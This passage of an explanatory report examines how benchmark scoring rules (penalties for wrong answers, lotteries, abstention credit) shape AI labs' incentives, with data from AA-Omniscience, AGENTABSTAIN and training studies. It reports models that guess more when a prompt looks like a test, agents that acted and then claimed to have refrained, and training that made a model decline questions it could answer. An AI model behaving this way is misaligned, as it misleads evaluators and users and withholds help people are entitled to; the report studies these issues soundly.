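A gap of 3 percentage points is 3 questions on a 100-question test but 15 questions on a 500-question test. Lengthening the test therefore cuts the chance that the gamble works from about 1 in 17 to about 1 in 4,000. A lab that cared only about first place would still gamble on the longer test. But any other reason to want a good score, such as customers who look at the error rate, would easily outweigh so small a chance.

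Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a similar effect of length in simulated forecasting tournaments. In a five-question tournament against 30 others, a perfect forecaster had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three when reporting honestly and a 17.3% chance when distorting two forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less in tournaments longer than about ten questions. The 17.3% may be slightly too high because it is the best result from the many distortions they tried.

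A long test protects less against guessing when the top scores are close. A model one question behind the leader can pass it 18% of the time by guessing on four questions, whether the test has 100 questions or 5,000. Opportunities to gain rank this way probably vary a lot between leaderboards. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 percentage points on one of their 14 benchmarks and by 3.86 on another.

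Multiple submissions make gambling more attractive because a lab can discard the failures. If the trailing lab entered five versions of its model, each making 14 independent guesses, the chance that at least one took the lead would be 26%. Kaggle's 2014 basketball contest let each team submit two entries and counted only the better one, according to *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). A team with two entries can also pick opposite winners in the same game, so that one entry is sure to be right.

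Guessing is riskier still when the questions depend on the same uncertain fact. Suppose all 14 questions refer to one of two towns with the same name, and the model has a 40% chance of choosing the right one. It will get all 14 right if it does and all 14 wrong if it doesn't. The expected loss is still 2.8 points, but the chance of taking the lead is now 40%. Paleka and colleagues describe a larger version, in which a model must forecast the events of 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 US presidential election. An honest model averages over both results, while a model built to top the ranking would assume one of them throughout. They say it is unclear whether current models do this, partly because each model's forecasts aren't very consistent with each other.

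### Who takes risks

Research on contests mostly supports the idea that followers gamble and leaders play safe. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-take-all race in which either competitor can make a risky move. Only the follower makes the move when its return is low, but both make it when its return is high, because it is then a good investment for either of them. Guessing with a 40% chance of being right, under a penalty of 1, is a low-return move. The overcautious leader in the earlier example faced a rival that could not improve, but a leader whose rival can improve has more reason to take good bets.

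*Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews evidence from real markets. Less able chicken producers chose methods with more variable results, and mutual fund managers who were behind the industry average at midyear made their portfolios riskier. But a 2003 study found that among fund managers who faced interim reviews, the leaders took more risk. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Hvide (2002) that winner-take-all competitors who can choose their level of risk will take as much as possible and make no effort.

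When many labs compete, taking risks can improve a lab's chance of first place even if all the labs are equally good. Suppose there are ten such labs, and luck makes each lab's score vary normally with the same spread. A lab that doubles the spread of its own score without changing the average raises its chance of first place from 10% to 24%. If the gamble also lowers its average by one standard deviation of a rival's score, its chance is still 12%. Against a single equal rival, doubling the spread would not help, and adding the lower average would cut its chance from 50% to 33%.

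### A policy set in advance

A Kaggle contestant can adjust the forecast for a single game. A lab instead trains how readily its model answers questions in general, usually before it knows exactly how far behind it will be. Training the model to guess more on one test tends to make it guess more on other tests and with customers, some of whom will leave if it invents things. The lab also can't have the model keep guessing until it takes the lead and then stop. With enough questions, that strategy would succeed about 20% of the time in the 3-point example, instead of 5.8%.

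A lab has less reason to gamble when it can only set a threshold and luck already affects the result. Suppose a lab expects to finish 15 points behind a rival on a 500-question test, and luck gives that gap a standard deviation of 10 points. Without extra guesses, the lab already has about a 7% chance of winning. With a penalty of 1, lowering its threshold from 50% improves that chance, but only until the threshold reaches about 46%. Below that, the points it expects to lose outweigh the benefit of a more variable score. A lab that expects to be 15 points ahead would raise its threshold to about 54%, and users would hardly notice either change.

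For most labs in most contests, the penalty should still work roughly as intended. The exception is a lab that can adapt to a particular leaderboard, for example by running many versions on a public test and publishing only the one whose guesses happened to be right. An open rubric could also make it easier to train a model that guesses more readily when the prompt looks like a test and is careful otherwise.

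### Making the winner partly random

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. They solve this by choosing the winner by lottery and giving better forecasters better odds.

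They call the method ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. It builds on a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which compares each forecaster with the average of the others. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others).

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which then moves up or down with the score. Because this chance rises linearly with a forecaster's own score, the report that maximizes her expected score also maximizes her chance of winning. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

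The drawback is that good forecasters often lose. With n competitors, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing nine others wins at most 20% of the time.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event, and whoever wins the most lotteries wins the contest. A contestant can't make a single lottery riskier without changing the chance of winning it, because each lottery can only be won or lost. Forecasting honestly is therefore still the best strategy if the events are independent. With enough events, the best forecaster almost always wins. The operator can also rank everyone by lotteries won.

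### What it would cost a leaderboard

This example applies the first version to the two labs that are 3 points apart, using a 100-question test. To fit the formula, a right answer counts as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a wrong answer as 0. The trailing lab has a 49.3% chance of first place if its model abstains and 48.6% if it guesses on 14 questions. Guessing no longer helps the trailing lab, but the ranking is now little better than a coin toss at putting the stronger lab first.

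With one lottery per question, the better-scoring lab would come first about 56% of the time on 100 questions. If the gap stayed at 3%, that would rise to about 63% on 500 questions and 93% on 10,000.

A contest with more competitors needs more questions. Frongillo and colleagues proved how many are enough for each method and proposed an alternative that is only approximately truthful. It also picks the winner at random, but no single report can change the odds by much. The table applies their formulas to a contest that should have a 95% chance of picking a winner whose accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.1 of the best.

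| Method | 10 competitors | 100 competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| One lottery per question | 29,600 | 444,000 |
| Approximately truthful method | 120,000 | 166,000 |

These numbers guarantee success in the worst case, so a real contest might need far fewer questions. But 0.1 is a wide margin for a leaderboard, and narrowing it to 0.01 would require 100 times as many questions. For comparison, SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. The formulas also assume independent questions, although *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) gives a guarantee for some kinds of correlation.

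Lotteries would give labs a new reason to submit many models. Every entry starts with an equal chance of winning, so a lab could raise its odds by submitting ten mediocre models. The operator would have to limit each lab to one entry.

The operator would also have to hide the scores. If it published them, journalists and buyers could rank the models by score themselves, and the contest would again reward gambling. A longer test with the ordinary penalty score would remove most of the incentive to gamble and still let readers see how well each model did.

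## What has happened where leaderboards penalize wrong answers?

The main public leaderboard with an ordinary penalty for wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued against grading without a penalty for much the same reasons as Kalai and colleagues.

### How AA-Omniscience works

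*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model can't search the web for the answer (24.8), so it has to rely on what it already knows.

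The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 100 times the penalty score with L = 1. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This rubric falls between closed and open, since the prompt mentions that errors are worse than abstentions but leaves out the size of the penalty.

A correct answer that is too imprecise, such as "25" for the coal coke question, scores 0, the same as an abstention. A model can therefore round the number to avoid the penalty for a wrong decimal.

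Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, imprecise answers and abstentions.

At launch, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model answering "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth. The table shows four of the launch models, and some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

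| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy of all 36 models but ranks last among these four. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that answered fewer than half as many questions correctly, ranks above it.

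### The leader a year later

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so most models score lower on the new version. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and the highest accuracy, 79%. Three settings of the model took the top three places by both score and accuracy, in the same order, so the penalty did not change the top three.

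All of the improvement in the top score seems to come from knowing more, not from caution. Fable's score of 67 with 79% right means that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which leaves 9% for abstentions and imprecise answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, higher than the 49% of Claude 4.1 Opus, the first leader. At the older model's rate, Fable would have given slightly fewer wrong answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two models took different tests, and a model that knows more is left with harder questions, perhaps including some whose official answer is wrong.

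A one-point penalty for wrong answers also matters less as models learn more. A model that knows 36% of the answers and gets the rest wrong scores −28, and it would gain 64 points by abstaining on every question it would get wrong. A model that knows 79% would gain only 21.

Other models had the lowest hallucination rates. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had rates of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate alone is a poor basis for ranking models.

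### Have labs responded?

Some labs' models became much more cautious in the months after the launch. According to Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the list in spring 2026, at 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the penalty ranking in about March with a score of 33 and 55% accuracy. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was still first on accuracy with 56% but had scored only 13, which means it answered nearly every question. The newer model gave roughly 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and its accuracy was only one percentage point lower.

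The changes may have been a response to the leaderboard, but the timing also fits other explanations. Anthropic had trained Claude 4.5 Haiku to be cautious before AA-Omniscience existed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* credits training for honesty with narrowing the gap in released models. Customer complaints about invented answers could also explain the changes, as could the argument Kalai and colleagues published two months before the launch. The examples above are also the models that stood out, so they may not be typical. Over the same period, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the lead in accuracy, with 57%.

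A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. A better test would give each lab's old and new models questions from another source, without telling them they can abstain. If a lab had tuned its model for the leaderboard's prompt, much of the increase in abstentions should disappear.

In 2025, OpenAI published error and abstention rates alongside accuracy when it compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, but in an article about hallucination rather than a launch announcement. A lab probably gets less attention for a score that penalizes wrong answers if it leaves that score out of its launch announcement than for the right-or-wrong scores that Google and OpenAI have included in theirs.

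### A perverse incentive in the main index

Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The index includes AA-Omniscience but doesn't use its penalty score. Instead, it gives up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. This has an odd effect on the score of a model that already answers most questions correctly. The table shows how Fable's points from AA-Omniscience would change if 30 of its 3,000 responses were different.

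| Change | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% | 10.04 |
| 30 abstentions become right answers | 80% | 60% | 10.00 |
| 30 wrong answers become right | 80% | 55% | 10.25 |
| 30 wrong answers become abstentions | 79% | 52% | 10.28 |

Fable would lose points if it learned the answers to 30 questions it now abstains on. Each new right answer shrinks the group of questions it doesn't answer correctly, so its wrong answers make up a larger share of that group. Fable would also gain more by abstaining on 30 questions it now gets wrong than by getting them right.

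For a model with accuracy c and hallucination rate h, answering one more question raises the index only if its chance of being right exceeds

1 / (3 − 2c − h).

The launch results above put this threshold at 41% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 71% for GPT-5 and 118% for Fable. No answer can reach 118%, so even a right answer would lower Fable's score. The effect is only a few hundredths of a point, and a lab is unlikely to train its model to forget things for that gain. But under the plain penalty score, the threshold is the same for every model and a right answer never lowers the score.

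### How the penalty chooses the winner

If one model gives both more right and more wrong answers than another, a large enough penalty per wrong answer will reverse their order. The penalty must exceed the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, rescored published results and found eight such reversals at penalties below 2.3, and they highlight two, at 0.041 and 0.834.

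In OpenAI's earlier figures, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are 2 points apart on right answers and 49 on wrong ones, so almost any penalty for wrong answers favors GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 0.834 points per wrong answer, a model with 16% accuracy passes one with 39%, which fits Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 in the launch table. That order is much less secure, because GPT-5 would have stayed ahead if Artificial Analysis had deducted 0.8 of a point per wrong answer instead of a full point.

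Fable, the current leader, is also sensitive to the penalty. It gets 79% right and 12% wrong, so its score falls to zero at a penalty of about 6.6. At 9, it would score −29, and a model that refused every question would beat it. A hypothetical rival with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4%, like the most cautious Gemini models, would pass Fable at a penalty of just under 2. This assumes that neither model changes its behavior when the penalty changes, which is reasonable as long as the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

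The operator can also change the winner by deciding what counts as wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three products that answer questions from a customer's own documents. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents did not contain the answer. The paper counted any answer to those questions as wrong, even if it was true, because the products were supposed to rely on the documents. The last column shows the results without that rule.

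| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 | L = 9 without the special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Google's product has the highest accuracy and almost never abstains. In the published scores, it falls from second at L = 1 to last at L = 9, behind CustomGPT.ai. Without the special rule, it would be first at L = 1 and second at L = 9. The reversal depends entirely on those 18 questions, and it favors CustomGPT.ai, where do Rosario and colleagues disclose that they work. The rule is defensible, since someone searching a contract doesn't want an answer from the model's general knowledge. But it measures whether a product keeps to the documents, and a reader who saw only the ranking would mistake it for a penalty on false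 answers.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

An operator could test a model at several stated penalties instead of choosing one. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the increase was too small. In November 2026, Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reported a less encouraging result for open models.

Moon asked 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters the same factual questions at different thresholds. One prompt gave only the scoring rule, and the other also told the model to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". These are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained.

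| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line about the format raised abstention by about 70 points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did nothing useful in either condition, and models given only the rule abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

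Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely changed how often they abstained as the threshold rose, even with the "I abstain" line present. Moon did not run these tests on the strongest commercial models, so the results don't contradict the earlier experiment.

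A model's abstention rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. In Moon's study, models abstained 55% of the time when they were given permission to but no threshold. A lab could raise its score by training its model to respond well to the specific wording the leaderboard uses to invite abstention.

Moon also tried having a separate step, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. This step used the model's own assessment of each answer to estimate the chance that it was right, and withheld the answer if the chance was below the threshold. The method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%, so it did respond to the rule. But tuning the estimates requires questions with known answers. When Moon tuned the method on one set of questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it could do worse than abstaining on everything.

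### When training for a penalty goes wrong

If models don't follow a threshold on their own, labs can try to train them to do so. Che and colleagues show how this training can produce a model that abstains on everything.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters under a penalty of 4.5 points per wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Four-fifths of the questions were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a right answer, and the rest were easy, with at least a 90% chance. If the typical chances are 25% and 95%, a model that answers everything averages −2.36 points per question, one that always abstains averages 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.15. Nearly all the possible gain over answering everything therefore comes from abstaining, and the small remainder comes from learning which questions to answer.

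The model learned to avoid even questions it could answer correctly. Within ten training steps, its typical chance of answering an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%, but when the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got about 95% right. The training reward meanwhile rose toward zero, so a lab watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The model has trouble recovering because the training pushes it to change its probability of answering, q, with a strength proportional to q(1 − q). That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, so the push toward answering easy questions becomes 2,500 times weaker. Labs usually add a second force that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but it shrinks by the same factor. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did start answering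 again after roughly 6,000 steps.

Training can also err in the other direction, teaching the model to answer questions it should decline. A popular method has the model respond to the same question several times and rescales the rewards within each group of responses. When the model rarely answers, a group contains at most one answer, and the rescaling erases the size of the penalty. The model is then trained as if the penalty L were 1, so a lab that wanted a threshold of 82% would get one of 50%.

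Neither failure is inevitable. The small model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 still answered about 66% of its questions. Che and colleagues chose their mixture of questions so that answering every one would be heavily penalized, and they used a single family of models. They also found a remedy. During training, they made the model answer every question and report its confidence, and rewarded it for being right and for reporting its confidence accurately. They applied the threshold only afterward. The share of questions answered and the accuracy then both rose.

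Moon's attempts at training show that a learned habit of abstaining can be shallow. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, a model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt.

### Gaming abstention

If a benchmark gives credit for abstaining, a model can game it by abstaining too much, so some benchmarks also test whether the model acts when it should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, everything is in order and the agent should do the job. In the other, a single change, such as a missing tool or contradictory dates in two files, makes the job impossible or unwise. The agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly.

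An agent that always refuses therefore scores zero, as does one that always acts. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

Even with pairing, a benchmark still has to define what counts as an abstention. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37.6%. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user may believe the job is done. Giving full credit for silent inaction would raise one model's score by 24.1 points. Partial credit would leave the ranking essentially unchanged, so the risk comes mainly from giving full credit.

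A grader who reads only the agent's final message can make the opposite mistake and credit an agent with refraining when it acted. In 115 runs, an agent carried out the action and then claimed to have refrained. Other agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Liu and colleagues caught most of the false claims by checking each agent's action log, which an operator can do for a canceled flight. Half of the tasks asked only for a report, so they left no such action to check, and on those tasks 17 of the 115 false claims passed.

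## Can one lab or leaderboard switch alone?

Switching to scoring that rewards abstention depends on both labs, which decide whether to train their models to abstain when they are probably wrong, and leaderboard operators, which decide which score to rank models by. Each has some reason to wait for the other. A lab that trains for abstention while readers still compare models by accuracy will score lower, and an operator that ranks by a score that penalizes wrong answers while labs and journalists still quote accuracy may end up with a ranking nobody uses.

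### How much attention is enough?

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested can stand in for the lab's decision. With the check, a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree. When the prompt left out the scoring rule, the check lowered all four models' accuracy and raised all four penalty scores at L = 1. Whatever its rivals do, each lab therefore scores better without the check if every buyer reads accuracy, and better with it if every buyer reads the penalty score.

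Real audiences are mixed. Let w be the share of attention that goes to the penalty score, with the rest going to accuracy, and suppose a lab wants the highest average of the two scores, weighted by attention. The check costs the lab (1 − w) · loss, where the loss is the drop in accuracy, and earns it w · gain, where the gain is the rise in the penalty score. It pays when

w > loss / (loss + gain).

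Kalai and colleagues did not calculate this tipping weight, but it follows from their scores.

| Model | Lab | Accuracy lost | Penalty score gained | Tipping weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

OpenAI would adopt the check once about a quarter of the attention went to the penalty score, while Google would need more than half. This is because the check removed about four of GPT-5's wrong answers for each right answer it removed, but only about two of Gemini's. The share for Claude could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, because the published scores have only two decimal places.

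A lab that gives a share w of its concern to a score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and the rest to accuracy, is in effect competing on a leaderboard that deducts w points per wrong answer. A leaderboard operator with few readers can make up for a small w by raising the penalty. Deducting three points would cut every tipping weight to a third, Google's from 0.53 to 0.18, but a penalty that high can put a model that refuses every question in first place.

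Better training also lowers the tipping weight, because the check is a crude way to make a model cautious. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 20 points on the penalty score over its predecessor and lost one point of accuracy, which gives a tipping weight of about 0.05. The newer model may have known more, in which case its caution lowered accuracy by more than one point.

### Places instead of points

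A lab that cares about rank faces different drawbacks. Here is how each model's rank among the four would change if only its lab adopted the check.

| Model | Place on accuracy | Place on the penalty score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | first → first | first → first |
| GPT-5 | joint second → third | third → second |
| Grok 4 | joint second → last | last → second |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | last → last | second → second |

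Google can switch alone without losing its place on accuracy. Gemini scores 0.61 with the check, still well ahead of the 0.49 that GPT-5 and Grok score without it. But Google wouldn't gain a place either, so it would need another reason to switch, such as complaints from customers. The same is true of Anthropic, whose model Claude is already last on accuracy. xAI has the most at stake, because Grok would fall behind Claude on accuracy, though only by one point.

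Each lab's rank also depends on what the other labs do, even if every reader looks only at accuracy. If all four adopt the check, their accuracy order is Gemini, GPT-5, Grok, Claude, which is almost the order they started in, and their users get far fewer wrong answers. But xAI could then drop the check, which would return Grok's accuracy to 0.49 and move it into second place, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.42. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but someone always gains by defecting. As long as readers look only at accuracy, an agreement to abstain would need someone to enforce it.

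The labs' later releases only partly fit this reasoning. By spring 2026, Google, the leader on accuracy, had released a much more cautious model. But xAI had too, even though by the same reasoning it had the most to lose.

### When attention follows the labs

So far, the audience's attention to penalty scores has been fixed. But it may grow as more labs compete on them, because buyers can hardly compare models on a number that only one lab advertises. The following example is not from any of the papers, and its weights are assumptions. Let j be the number of other labs that have switched. The weight on the penalty score is 0.25 + 0.15j in one version and 0.20 + 0.15j in the other. Labs again care about points, and the tipping weights are the same as above.

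| Other labs that have switched | Higher start: weight | Labs that gain by switching | Lower start: weight | Labs that gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | OpenAI | 0.20 | none |
| 1 | 0.40 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 0.35 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 2 | 0.55 | all four | 0.50 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| 3 | 0.70 | all four | 0.65 | all four |

With the higher starting weight, OpenAI switches on its own. That raises the weight for the others to 0.40, which is enough for Anthropic to switch, and xAI and Google then follow. With the lower starting weight, no lab wants to go first, but if all four had switched, none would want to go back. If OpenAI and Anthropic switched together, xAI would follow, and then Google.

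A difference of five percentage points in the starting weight thus determines whether the industry changes by itself. The exact values mean little, since some margins are smaller than the rounding in the scores.

The lower start calls for trust rather than enforcement. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, give a condition for when a company should cooperate. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other company will too. It should cooperate if

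p · a + (1 − p) · b > p · c + (1 − p) · d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. If payoffs are proportional to the weighted scores, OpenAI loses 0.010 by switching alone and gains 0.035 by switching along with Anthropic. It should switch if it sees more than a 22% chance that Anthropic will. Anthropic also loses 0.010 by going alone but gains only 0.005 if OpenAI joins it, so it would have to be 67% sure.

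Labs may not need a formal agreement. If OpenAI accepted the small loss for one release, Anthropic would find it worthwhile to follow, and OpenAI would then be ahead. Askell and colleagues note that repeated interaction generally makes cooperation easier, and labs release models every few months. Anyone with access to a rival's released model can also easily check its caution by running a factual test, while most promises about safety work are much harder to check from outside.

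Attention might not grow as assumed. Once most models rarely invent things, buyers might take that for granted and go back to comparing accuracy. If the weight started at 0.45 and fell by 0.10 with each lab that switched, OpenAI and Anthropic would switch and the other two labs would not.

### Why old benchmarks last

An operator with a new metric competes for attention with tests that already have years of results. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez examined a registry of 248 benchmarks. They measured each benchmark's influence by its citations and GitHub stars, then divided that influence among its authors' institutions. Three institutions held about 49% of the total, and the largest held 31%. The most prolific model developer, by contrast, had produced about 17% of models. The shares are rough because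 a language model inferred where the authors worked.

Popular benchmarks attract more use because a new result is most meaningful when people can compare it with many old ones. The paper simulates this with a series of evaluators who either publish a new benchmark or pick an existing one, strongly preferring popular benchmarks but avoiding those that others have overused. Strengthening that avoidance did little to spread their attention across benchmarks, but introducing new benchmarks did, even at a rate of one per 10,000 choices. That rate adds only about one benchmark over the simulation's 10,000 steps, so such a sharp change is surprising and may depend on how many benchmarks existed at the start.

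If the simulation is right, founding new tests does more than criticizing old ones, but Kalai and colleagues recommend that operators rescore the established benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests get too little attention to outweigh them. The tipping weights support their view, at least for a one-point penalty. A new leaderboard would need about a quarter of the attention before one of the four labs adopted the check, and more than half before all of them did, while an established leaderboard already has an audience.

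### What an operator risks

The operator of an established benchmark risks losing that audience by switching. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists the break with older scores among the real drawbacks of a switch, along with having to choose the penalty and label the questions that have no answer. It recommends that operators first publish the new score beside the old one, and make it the main score only after showing that the ranking changes in ways that matter.

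The paper's rescoring of eight models' 2024 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, suggests how rankings might change when a leaderboard switches. OpenAI's o1-preview, which answered 42.7% correctly, led on accuracy and also at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 2 it fell to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered 5.7% correctly and didn't attempt 75%, took first place. A buyer who saw that model on top would probably stop trusting the leaderboard. Today's leading models answer many more factual questions correctly, so an operator that switched now could avoid most of this embarrassment. On AA-Omniscience, for example, one model leads on both accuracy and the penalty score.

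An operator that runs all the tests itself, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index, seems to have less trouble breaking with old scores. According to The Decoder, version 4.0 replaced three older tests with a new set that included AA-Omniscience, and the top score fell from 73 to 50. VentureBeat explains that the best models had mastered the old tests, so those tests no longer helped buyers choose among them.

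The operator has kept changing the index since then. In September, it removed another test that models had mastered and gave more weight to hidden questions to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It made both changes without waiting for other operators. It also seems to know that readers dislike upheaval, because after a smaller update in August it assured them that rankings "remain largely consistent" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

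Artificial Analysis has slowly increased its support for abstention. In June 2026, its index gave a 4% weight to a low hallucination rate and 8% to accuracy on the same questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The later version 5.0.1 gives them 5% and 10%. Even a 5% weight can be enough for the consistency check to raise a model's score. If GPT-5's SimpleQA results carried over to AA-Omniscience, the check would lower its score by 0.7 index points through lost accuracy, but add 3.1 points by cutting its hallucination rate from 86% to 24%. The other three models would also gain.

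But most of the remaining 85% of the index gives no credit for declining a task. If GPT-5's new caution also lowered its scores for coding, science and office work by more than about 3.2 points on average, its overall score would fall. The index therefore rewards a lab for making its model cautious only about factual questions.

A leaderboard operator can take a bigger step in fields where readers already fear errors. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of 120 legal tasks and gives a model zero on any task where the model makes a material hallucination. AA-Omniscience makes up 30% of its finance and accounting index, though Artificial Analysis describes that component as a measure of what models can recall.

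A lab can also set up its own reliability ranking. Google DeepMind did so on November 24, 2026, with Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions and gives credit only if a model gets them right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took the first two places and Google's best came third. The exam measures consistency, and a model presumably gets no credit for abstaining. Still, Google published the ranking without waiting for other labs, even though a rival leads it.

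### Stating the rule in the question

Open rubrics, which state the scoring rule, remove much of the need for labs to switch together. A model that follows the stated rule still guesses when only right answers count, so its lab can teach it to abstain under other rules without losing accuracy. That makes the loss in the formula zero, so the tipping weight is also zero.

A leaderboard operator can state its scoring rule without anyone else's agreement and still rank models by accuracy. Epoch AI did this when it changed its prompt to describe SimpleQA Verified as a guessing game. The change makes new results harder to compare with older ones, because it helps cautious models most. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, telling models that only right answers counted raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.71.

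A lab can still train its model to be careful only where a prompt states a penalty. It has reason to do so while some leaderboards rank by accuracy without stating a rule.

In a small test, adding one sentence that told AI models not to guess greatly reduced how often they made up facts. *Calling the AI bluff*, by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, describes 42 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contained a requested fact and the other did not, but both contained a decoy, such as an old price when the task was to find the current one. The 16 models made up 70.7% of the missing facts without the instruction and 20.2% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of 36 chances without the instruction and 6 with it. The marketplace ran each model only once, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the overall difference is too large to be luck.

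These results are less discouraging for companies that build products on a model, because they can put "do not guess" in its standing instructions. They would benefit directly if open rubrics led models to follow such rules more closely. People using an ordinary chatbot depend on the lab's default behavior. A test of that default has to leave the rule out, so the tipping weights apply again.

### Ways to move together

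The least demanding agreement would be a common reporting standard, under which labs would publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with every result on a factual test. OpenAI has already done this when comparing two of its models. Kalai and colleagues trace a "net score", the penalty score with L = 1, to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The agreement would mainly have to settle which tests everyone uses.

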